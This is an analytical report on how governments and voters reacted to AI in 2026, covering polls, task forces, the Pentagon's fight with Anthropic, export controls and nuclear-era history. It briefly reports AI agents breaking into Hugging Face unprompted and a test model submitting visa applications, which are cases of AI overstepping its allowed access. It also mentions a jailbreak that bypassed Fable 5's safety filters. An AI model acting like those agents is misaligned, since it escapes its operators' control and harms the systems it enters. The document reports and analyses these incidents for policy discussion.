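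A Senate subcommittee then held a hearing on "rogue AI". An observer quoted by thezvi thought that senators from both parties understood the main ideas and wanted new legislation quickly. One senator asked whether Congress should outlaw recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Such a law would be direct government control of AI research. However, the observer was sympathetic to the cause, and asking about a ban doesn't commit a senator to supporting one.

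Officials with existing powers could act sooner. California's attorney general sent OpenAI an investigative subpoena about the break-in, which required the company to hand over information but did not restrict what it could build. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer and competition law, investigated OpenAI and Anthropic over hacking and loss of control. The FTC added that it did not want to get in the way of American dominance in AI.

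Congress had little opportunity to act during the weeks when voters were paying most attention, because the House of Representatives was in recess until November. Even a popular bill would have had to wait, and Downs would have expected some voters to lose interest by then.

### What voters wanted and how much they cared

Most Americans wanted AI to slow down. In late September AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a survey of 2,140 adults, found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll that The Straits Times reported, 55% said a slowdown would be good and 13% said it would be bad. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development without stopping it.

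AI was a much lower priority for voters. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote in the November elections. That put it 11th of 16 issues, just behind gun policy. The economy came first with 84%. David Shor, a pollster who works with Democrats, ranked AI 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime, in a post that thezvi reproduces.

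Shor also found that 64% of voters thought it very or somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, even though voters ranked the subject 22nd. Some may think the danger is far away, and others may doubt that their vote can affect it. AP-NORC found that 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, while those who chose a party were divided almost equally between Democrats and Republicans.

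The salience of AI also changed faster than opinion about it. Shor reported that salience had risen as much in one week as in the previous year. The share of Americans who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was bad for society rose only from 36% in August to 39% in September, a change about as large as the margin of error for the sample of 1,277 people. The September news apparently made people care more about an opinion they already held.

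The increase was also uneven. In Pew's survey, 54% of voters who backed Democrats called AI very important, compared with 34% of those who backed Republicans. Trump could therefore ignore the subject with less political risk than a Democratic president, even though most Republicans also thought AI was moving too fast.

Many voters cared more about data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models. Data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Pew found that 61% of voters disliked politicians who supported building them nearby, and only 8% liked such politicians.

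The backlash against data centers is weak evidence of alarm about superhuman AI. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) describes a survey in which researchers asked 1,000 adults to explain their views in their own words. Of the respondents, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% mentioned their quality of life, including noise, and 10% mentioned electricity and other bills. Only 13% expressed a general distrust of AI or its industry.

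The same researchers counted 41 ballot measures in November to limit data centres, of which voters approved 40. They included an outright ban on construction in Ohio and a 180-day halt in Maine. These binding votes were the most direct effect of public anger on the industry in these years. But a company that can't build in Ohio can build in another state and train the same model there. Enough state bans would limit the industry's computing power, but only as a side effect of rules about water, noise and electricity.

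### The White House accord and the task forces

The federal response began on 29 September, when Trump and the heads of AI companies signed an accord that he called "morally binding", meaning no court can enforce it. According to the Czech news site iDNES.cz (2026), the companies agreed to set up strong internal controls to monitor what their models can do, create teams to run the controls, work with independent outside auditors, and form an independent committee to oversee the teams.

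On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force. His administration prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", even for today's models. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and the chairman of the FTC would lead it. The members also included Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

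The charter that the Force adopted on 15 October gave it until 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology. The Next Web's *Trump's AI task force starts work* (2026) describes the first meeting, at which the members asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk covering cybersecurity, biological dangers and the control of models. The members did not discuss new laws or rules.

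The Force's leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate companies reporting incidents late or failing to correct them. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, would build a system for laboratories to report break-ins and similar problems early. The first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

Ignoring this warning would break no new rule, but a company might still hesitate to do so because one of the Force's leaders also runs the FTC, which was already investigating two developers. There is no evidence yet of how companies responded.

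The Justice Department set up its own task force in a memo of 13 October, which it made public on 5 November. According to National Law Review (2026), the task force coordinates criminal and civil cases that involve AI, keeps investigations from interfering with each other, recommends priorities to prosecutors and deals with the Super Intelligence Force. It also writes guidance on prosecutions and advises on laws that would promote AI "without burdensome regulation".

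Its remaining duty is to take over the work of an AI task force that the department created in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws in court. The same body therefore directs the prosecution of people who misuse AI and opposes states that try to regulate it. Prosecutors may also have to notify the task force before they open an AI investigation or bring charges. According to National Law Review, this will probably slow investigations and give companies' lawyers another office to approach.

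Officials met six signatories of the accord on 3 December: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, the chipmaker Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that by 31 December 2026 each company would form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for controls that stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 each would have minimum standards for those controls, and would "aim to" have a board committee review whether it was keeping to the accord.

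These deadlines make the promises easier to check. If a company has no auditor in January, journalists and members of Congress can ask why. But each company chooses and pays its own auditor and writes its own standards. The White House announced no penalty for missing a deadline and did not say what would happen if an auditor found a dangerous model.

### Why the White House acted

The timing suggests that attention mattered more than the break-in. The agents broke into Hugging Face in July, but the White House signed nothing until the end of September, about three weeks after Coxon's resignation and five weeks before an election. Officials could have arranged a voluntary accord in August if the break-in alone had alarmed them enough.

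Other factors complicate this comparison. The facts about the break-in came out gradually, and the senators at the hearing also knew about several other incidents, so officials may have acted in September because they had learned more by then. The heads of the companies had also begun to ask for a slowdown, so the government no longer had to overcome their resistance.

The idea of a voluntary agreement predated both events. *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies"* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Jones Walker, mentions a June 2026 executive order that directed officials to develop a voluntary framework with frontier developers. As Kingdon would have expected, when the public became alarmed, the White House used the kind of proposal it already had.

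The accident probably influenced the companies' promises more than Coxon's warning did. Controls that keep a model out of systems it isn't supposed to enter directly address what happened at Hugging Face. Coxon warned about human extinction, and neither the accord nor the December deadlines would require anyone to delay a more powerful model.

Rivalry with China helps explain why the accord was voluntary, because Trump's main public reason for opposing a slowdown was that China would benefit. It also explains the Justice Department's task force better than either of the other causes. The department's memo said American leadership in AI must be safeguarded, and the first wrongdoers it named were "foreign state and state-sponsored actors". The memo treated misuse by foreigners and criminals as the danger, whereas at Hugging Face nobody had told the agents to attack.

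The Super Intelligence Force is harder to assign to one cause. Trump announced it during the wave of attention, and it dealt with incidents first. But he chose the head of the intelligence services to chair it, gave another leading post to a Pentagon official, and asked it to keep America ahead in superintelligence. This fits Bostrom's forecast that security agencies would get involved. So far the Force has commissioned a report and asked for information, which is far less than the takeover Bostrom considered possible.

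### The case against regulation

Trump argues that the United States must not slow down AI development because China would gain an advantage (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). He also expects AI to make the country rich, and says he is "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*. At the signing of the accord he emphasised self-regulation.

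The administration also objects to different rules in different states. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* (2026) describes the administration's executive orders for a "minimally burdensome" national policy, which technology companies had lobbied for. Early in 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national framework that would replace much of the states' regulation. Complying with different laws in fifty states is costly for companies. Critics of the proposal reply that blocking state rules before Congress has passed its own would leave almost none in force.

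Critics also dispute the argument about China. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours and wants AI development to slow down, thinks it's entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, though he gives no proof. If so, faster American progress would also speed up China's. At the Senate hearing, one senator argued that a tightly controlled communist state would never let its AI get out of control, so the two countries weren't really racing. Another thought China had no concern for human life.

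The public mostly sides with the critics. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% said developing AI safely was more important for the United States than staying ahead of the rest of the world, and 23% said the opposite. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government, but just under half said the same about competing with China. We can't tell from these answers who is right about China, since most people know little about its laboratories.

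The argument about China is strongest against a pause that only the United States would observe, because a rival could use the time to catch up and nobody could easily stop it. The argument is much weaker against compulsory incident reports or outside audits, which take up little of a developer's time. Trump's own officials have demanded prompt reports from the companies, so they presumably don't think reporting would make the United States lose the race. Their remaining disagreement with the critics is about whether such duties should be legally binding.

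### The election and the veto

On 3 November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress. Franzen (2026) reported the next morning, in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, that they had taken at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House seats from Republicans. According to Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, groups that had spent heavily to elect candidates friendly to the AI industry got few victories for their money.

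AI campaigners quickly claimed the result as a victory. Brendan Steinhauser, the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, said that voters had overwhelmingly rejected the big technology companies, and cited the group's own poll, in which 81% wanted candidates who support AI safety. This is poor evidence, because voters can support safety in general without giving anything up. Wiblin guessed more cautiously that AI was the fourth or fifth biggest reason for the swing.

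Even that may be too high. CBS News (2026) used its exit polls to explain the result and named the economy, the cost of living, tariffs, immigration and the war with Iran, but not AI. The survey in Talking Points Memo did find that opponents of data centres were more likely to favour Democrats, even after accounting for party and ideology. But it was conducted in August, and the correlation doesn't show whether data centres changed anyone's vote.

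The outgoing Congress had declined to pass laws restricting AI, and Democrats planned to introduce many bills in January, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). Two existing bills, the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act, had support in both parties. (A kill switch is a reliable way to shut an AI system down.) National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) lists them among the proposals most likely to attract enough senators.

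Some of the new proposals would give officials more control. Senator Maria Cantwell, who was in line to lead the committee that handles technology, wanted enforceable safety standards and independent audits before a model's release. Others suggested requiring AI companies to have a federal charter, as banks must, which would be a form of licensing. Democrats disagreed about which to pursue.

The president is the bigger obstacle. Before the election, Trump promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end a filibuster, a delaying tactic that lets a minority block a vote. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. Wiblin counts 56 Democratic senators and at least 250 Democratic representatives. If Democrats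 were united, they would need four Republican senators to pass an AI bill. To override a veto, they would need eleven Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, welcomes this arithmetic because he hopes the threat of a veto will force Congress to write light rules that address the main concerns without holding back innovation. Companies would probably accept such rules. But the same threat could stop every bill, because Trump has opposed binding safety rules in general and has no obvious reason to compromise on a mild bill.

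Congress can do some things without the president's agreement. It can attach AI provisions to the annual defence bill, which a president is reluctant to veto, and the Senate can reject his nominees. Committees can also force executives to testify under oath. Democrats on House committees had already asked five developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours. From January, they would be able to back such a request with a subpoena.

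Wiblin thinks the break-in and Coxon's resignation did more than anything else to build support in Congress, and guesses that only another event at least as shocking could overcome the veto. Such an event could be a rogue AI that nobody can fully shut down, or one that interrupts services ordinary people use. In November a series of outages hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and CNN, and some commentators used them to argue for kill switches. Clayton said investigators had found no link between the outages.

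Wiblin forecasts that accidents will be decisive. But Coxon's resignation harmed nobody and mattered only because people paid attention to it, so even Wiblin's own account suggests that a warning can move legislators, though not yet enough to pass a federal law.

In line with Kingdon's theory, Wiblin advises people to draft good legislation before the crisis. He expects the public to want a simple message, which he guesses will be "ban superintelligence". The day after the election, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat from Arizona, called for such a ban and a pause on advanced AI development.

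## How much control have governments taken over AI laboratories, and why?

By December 2026 Congress had passed no law that let federal officials stop an American company's AI research. But the president's officials already had broad powers over military production, government contracts and exports. In 2026 they used or threatened to use all of these against one frontier developer, Anthropic. The most drastic order, sent in a confidential letter, lasted less than three weeks.

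### Ordering a company to help

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets a president make companies answer questions about their business, which is how Joe Biden obtained reports on large training runs in 2023. It also lets the government require a company to fill government orders first, though the government still pays for them. For example, a factory that makes truck engines may have to fill an army order before its civilian ones.

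This power is easier to apply to engines than to AI models. In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, warned that he might invoke the Act to make Anthropic supply its model Claude without two restrictions on how it could be used. Federal regulations generally let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer won't accept its usual terms of sale, or if it doesn't make the product. Anthropic could have argued that the restrictions were part of its usual terms, and that a Claude retrained to ignore them would be a different product. The government could have replied that the Commerce Department may override such a refusal. No court had to decide, because Hegseth chose another penalty.

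As public attention to AI rose, Biden used the Defense Production Act to learn about the technology's possible dangers. Hegseth threatened to use the Act because he found AI useful and wanted fewer limits on it.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government department can choose its suppliers and bargain over terms, as any customer can. The US defence secretary can also exclude a company from sensitive computer systems as a "supply chain risk". Congress created this power in 2010 because it feared that the global trade in computer equipment left military systems open to attack.

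The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how Hegseth came to use it against an American company. Intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms always forbade the Pentagon to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision. The Pentagon nevertheless gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

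That autumn, officials demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with information about Americans. He offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to work without the restrictions. These threats contradict each other because they imply that the company is both a danger to national security and essential to it.

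Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

The formal designation followed on 3 March. Its only detailed justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had led the negotiations. Michael warned in it that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But Anthropic can't access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government later stopped relying on the memo's claim. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

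Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March in the same court's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. On 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the 2010 law covers sabotage by an adversary and gave Hegseth no power to order a general boycott. The Pentagon could still stop buying Claude.

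Hegseth had also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under a separate law, and the company had to challenge that designation in the federal appeals court in Washington. In April, the court left the designation in force during the case, according to the order excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The judges weighed a financial risk to one company against court interference in how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

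The appeals court upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would build Claude to refuse work that officials considered authorised. It accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026), but held that the company's motives didn't matter. In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was not the kind of risk the law covers. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the case was still open in November (Krumins and Ligon, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026).

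The pro-Trump America First Policy Institute (AFPI) put the Pentagon's case most clearly, arguing that a company can decline the government's business but can't expect to become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". The argument has some merit, because a soldier needs to know what a tool will do, and in 2025 the Centers for Disease Control found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests. That is a good reason to buy from another company, which Amodei had offered to make easy, but it doesn't explain why a company that sells uniforms to the army should have to stop using Claude for its accounts.

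The appeals court's ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in Pentagon work, but Anthropic can still do its research, publish it and sell Claude to almost everyone else. Anthropic estimated that if all the penalties took effect, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and billions of dollars in 2026 alone. The threat of such losses puts a lot of pressure on a company to change its product, but it doesn't give the government control of the company's research.

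This intervention aimed to remove safety restrictions, and public alarm about AI did not prompt it. Lin found that officials retaliated because Anthropic had taken the dispute to the press, so if she is right, publicity did play a part.

### Who suspended Fable 5?

In June 2026 Anthropic released two models with the same underlying abilities. Mythos 5 was for selected users, while Fable 5 was for everyone and had more safety filters. In a letter on 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, signed the letter, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

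The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't separate users by nationality at such short notice, so it switched both models off worldwide, although the Commerce Department's letter hadn't literally ordered that.

The apparent trigger was a warning from another American company, which told senior officials that researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safety filters. A user who bypassed the filters could find unknown flaws in software and write programs to exploit them. Anthropic disputed how serious this was. According to its statement in The Tech Portal's *US Govt asks Anthropic to cut access for its latest Fable 5* (2026), it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and other public models could find the same minor flaws without one. Outsiders had little way to judge who was right,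 because the letter didn't explain how the models would help a foreign military.

The department relied on two legal grounds. A 2018 law lets it place temporary controls on new technologies essential to national security. A regulation lets it tell a company privately that its exports need a licence if they might help the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why both grounds are doubtful. Someone in Paris who sends Fable a question receives an answer but not the model, so it is unclear whether Anthropic has exported anything. Mayer Brown points out that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department this power, which suggests that the department didn't already have it. The regulation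 on military intelligence was also an odd choice, because it concerns particular countries and the letter covered foreigners from every country.

A rival can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. This is a real problem, and Anthropic has complained about it. The government could cite distillation in reply, but under the department's own rules, a merely potential route to a technology doesn't count as releasing it.

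On 23 June a customer with employees in Canada sued to cancel the order. Three days later Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and certain "trusted partners" from the controls on Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that his letter mentioned no change for Fable 5. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, so the models were back while the lawsuit was still at an early stage.

For about two weeks, officials controlled Anthropic's research as well as its sales, because they decided whether its foreign researchers could work with the company's best models. They did this without a new law, a public hearing or a vote.

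The models' value to foreign militaries explains the order better than public alarm does, since that was the government's stated concern. The letter was confidential until Bloomberg published it on 16 June, and the wave of alarm over Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic came three months later. No serious accident had preceded the order either.

The earlier quarrel may also have made officials less patient with Anthropic. According to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), Amodei had resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily. But the quarrel can't fully explain their actions, because in the same month officials asked another developer to limit the release of its new models.

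### Testing before release

The United States and Britain both have government institutes that test advanced AI models. Companies take part voluntarily, and OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute in August 2024. A bad result can embarrass a company or lead it to delay a release, but neither institute has the legal power to stop one.

The executive order of 2 June 2026 kept this approach by calling for a voluntary framework with developers. After the Fable letter ten days later, developers could see what the government might do if it failed to persuade a company.

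On 26 June another developer previewed its new models for officials. At the government's request, it released them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The developer called this a "short-term step". When Fable returned, Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its future models before release. It also proposed working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

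Anthropic had a financial reason to cooperate. Investors had valued it at $965 billion in May, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Selling them would be harder if buyers thought the government might switch off its main product, so refusing a test could be very expensive even though the tests are legally voluntary.

A formal licence would in some ways protect companies better than this arrangement, because a licensing law usually states what an applicant must show and where it can appeal. Officials can now delay a release without publishing a standard or giving reasons. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could instead publish the technical features that would make a model subject to control, so every developer would know them in advance.

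The models' capabilities seem to have prompted the oversight. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) connects it with fears that military intelligence services in China or Russia would misuse the models. American agencies also wanted the technology. Lin's August order cites news reports that the National Security Agency began using an earlier version of Mythos in April, weeks after Hegseth had called Anthropic a security risk.

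### Federal shares in AI companies

The US government can buy shares in a company with money from Congress or accept them as part of a deal, and the size of its stake is a poor guide to how much control it gets. In August 2025 it took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, mostly in exchange for grants Intel was already due to receive, but got no seat on the board. In the same year it received a single "golden share" in US Steel, which lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters.

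In 2026 senior US officials held preliminary talks with AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, about taking shares or a portion of the profits, according to press reports cited in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The interest in profits suggests that the technology's economic value was at least part of the motive, since officials wouldn't need a share of the profits to make a model safer. A stake like the government's in Intel would leave researchers as free as before, but a golden share could give the president a veto over which models they train.

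### The argument over nationalisation

Nationalisation means the state takes ownership of a company or its assets. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known recent forecast of something close to it in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought it absurd to expect the US government to let a start-up develop superintelligence, given its military importance. He predicted some form of government project by 2027 or 2028, with the leading researchers working at a secure site. The companies might keep their owners and work for the state, much as Lockheed Martin builds fighter aircraft for the Pentagon.

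Aschenbrenner was right that officials would act suddenly once they saw what the models could do, and he was right about the motive. National security was the official reason for both the Pentagon's designation and the Fable order. But by December 2026 there was no sign of a secure site or a joint project, and the government had just spent months trying to drive one of the leading developers out of military work, which does not fit with starting such a project. His deadline is more than a year away, so it is too early to call the forecast wrong.

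Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own 50% of the large AI companies. If the purpose is to share the profits, non-voting shares would do that without giving officials a say over research. Voting shares would be riskier. In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, could refuse Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's demand, and a judge could later protect him, because the government was only a customer. If the government had owned half of Anthropic's voting shares, it could have tried to replace him.

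In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) goes further and proposes seizing the companies without paying for them. He argues that a few untrustworthy men control a weapon of mass destruction that threatens people's jobs and lives, and that the public's right to rule itself requires taking it from them. He notes that even Anthropic supports a bill that would let regulators block a model that risked killing more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage, but he considers these limits outrageously lax.

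Ackerman names the Defense Production Act as the way to take control of AI laboratories, but the Act would probably not be enough. Congress let the Act's power to requisition property lapse in 1953. When President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. The Constitution also requires the government to pay fairly for private property it takes.

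Ackerman says he wants the government to seize the AI industry partly because it is becoming so closely tied to the security agencies, which he distrusts. But a president who took over Anthropic could give those agencies a version of Claude without its rule against mass surveillance, one of the two limits the Pentagon had tried to remove.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes both "hard" nationalisation, in which the government owns AI companies outright, and "soft" nationalisation, in which it takes equity stakes or forms profit-sharing partnerships. He thinks both assume that AI is too important to leave to competing companies. He argues that if the government owned part of the industry, officials would choose which companies to support and which technical approaches to develop, and the public would lose the better products that competition might have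 produced. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

Lutnick's exemption for Mythos 5 supports the first part of this argument, because officials approved a list of more than 100 American companies and agencies that could use the model. But the government owned no part of Anthropic at the time, so barring the state from buying shares wouldn't prevent what Thierer fears, but a general law with published standards might. Competition also does little for people harmed by an AI system they never bought, so his case depends on those general rules being good.

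David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became Trump's AI adviser in 2025, argues that AI laboratories invite the government to nationalise their product when they compare it to nuclear weapons. Thierer lends this some support by observing that calls for nationalisation returned after Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was too powerful to release to the public immediately.

The events of 2026 support Sacks's view less. A report of a specific jailbreak prompted the Fable order, and the Pentagon acted against Anthropic for refusing a contract term and criticising the government in public. Intelligence agencies would also want a model that can find unknown software flaws, even if its maker described it modestly. Companies can make highly destructive weapons without losing their independence, as Lockheed Martin has done for decades.

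The administration moved away from a takeover in September 2026, when public fear was at its highest. It arranged the voluntary White House accord, and Trump rejected a slowdown. His officials also attacked effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose donors and members funded and staffed much of the AI safety field. According to *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026), critics of regulation used these attacks to discredit worries about AI before those worries could lead to laws. In a Politico poll that Forlini cites, 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

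### Control in China

China's government has more ways to direct AI companies than the American government has, and it uses them routinely. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public. The chatbot's answers must uphold "core socialist values" and must not encourage anyone to overthrow the state. These rules amount to licensing for products, and they exempt research on models that the Chinese public can't use.

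The Chinese state also has influence inside the companies. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok and makes the chatbot Doubao, and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. Communist Party committees operate in most large firms, and a 2017 law requires every organisation to help the intelligence services when asked. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, for fear they would reveal secrets. The US government has given its own citizens no instruction that controls researchers as directly.

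China hasn't nationalised its leading AI developers. DeepSeek and Alibaba are private companies, and both have published model weights for anyone to download. The Chinese government would be unlikely to have allowed this if it regarded the models as decisive weapons. It may think that Chinese companies gain more from having their models widely used than rivals gain from copying them.

Rivalry with the United States explains the travel advice, and the wish to control what people can read and say explains most of the rules on chatbots. Neither depends on public fear of superhuman machines. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. But the Chinese sample was more urban and better educated than the country as a whole, and people may be careful about what they tell a pollster in a state that censors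 the news. The timing of the rules is better evidence, because China's regulators issued binding rules on AI-generated text, images and sound on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

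## Why did states take over nuclear and rocket research?

Governments have taken over rocket and nuclear research far more completely than any government has yet taken over AI research. The German army took control of rocketry in the 1930s, and during the Second World War the US government took control of research on nuclear fission, the splitting of atoms that makes atomic bombs possible. Scientists and enthusiasts had started both fields with very little money, and newspapers had written excitedly about both before the state got seriously involved. This makes them good cases for checking whether public attention leads to state control.

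### Szilard's plan for secrecy

In a nuclear chain reaction, a particle called a neutron splits a uranium atom, releasing energy and more neutrons, which split other atoms. If each split causes two more, about 80 doublings would split every atom in a kilogram of uranium. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled from Germany to England, thought of such a reaction in 1933, before anyone knew of a material in which it would work.

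Szilard patented the idea in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, he wanted some control over how other people used his work. The historian Alex Wellerstein thinks Szilard mainly wanted the British military to notice the idea and pay for experiments (Grace, *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*), but the military did neither.

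Katja Grace conducted the interview for a case study of Szilard that MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, published in 2015. MIRI wanted to know whether someone who foresees a dangerous technology can do anything useful about it. MIRI's *New report* (2015) says that Szilard made several accurate predictions and that some of his efforts at secrecy succeeded, but that nobody had independently checked the study's conclusions.

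In 1935 Szilard proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists disliked secret science, suspected that he wanted to make money from his patent, and thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, which was true of the mechanisms he was considering at the time.

In December 1938 the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that neutrons could split uranium. Szilard, by then in New York, asked the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi to help keep further work secret. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" He thought a chain reaction was unlikely and that caution meant playing down the possibility. Szilard thought it meant assuming a chain reaction would happen.

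By mid-March 1939 Szilard and Fermi had found that splitting a uranium atom releases about two neutrons, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. German troops had just occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia. Fermi still disliked secrecy, but he went along with the majority and asked the journal *Physical Review* to delay their papers.

Szilard and his friends then proposed a wider agreement. Physicists would still send their papers to journals, to record who had made each discovery first, but the journals wouldn't print them until it was safe. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, as did a rival group in Washington. The plan still needed the agreement of Frédéric Joliot, who led the main French group.

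Joliot refused in early April. He believed in open science, and he expected someone else to publish first if he waited, which might cost his group the money it needed to develop nuclear power. The proposal also seemed to come from two refugees rather than from America's leading physicists. He and his colleagues had also seen press reports from Washington and thought the secret was out. One report wrongly stated that the Americans had already announced what the French had found. Newspaper attention therefore helped defeat the plan by making secrecy look pointless.

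On 22 April Joliot's group published an estimate that each split uranium nucleus releases three to four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Within days, scientists had written to the German education ministry and war office, and the British government was asking about Belgian stocks of uranium. Both governments responded to a technical paper that their own experts had explained to them, without any public campaign.

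### Front-page news and a small grant

The American public could read a great deal about fission in 1939. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), which collects reactions from that year, concludes that anyone who could read had the chance to learn that atomic bombs were conceivable. The Washington *Evening Star* put the discovery of fission on its front page on 28 January. Luis Alvarez, a physicist at Berkeley, learned about it from a newspaper. In the spring, a *New York Times* writer claimed that a tiny amount of the right kind of uranium would blow a hole 100 miles wide.

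They also found no organised opposition to the research and very little discussion of whether scientists should build a nuclear bomb. Most physicists thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all. We have no polls on how important ordinary people thought the subject was, but they probably ranked it low, since Europe was about to go to war.

The US government did very little. In March 1939 Fermi described the work to naval officers, who were more interested in powering submarines than in explosives. The navy offered $1,500 to the Carnegie Institution, a private research body in Washington, which declined the money. That summer a naval adviser told Szilard that regulations ruled out any meaningful contract with him.

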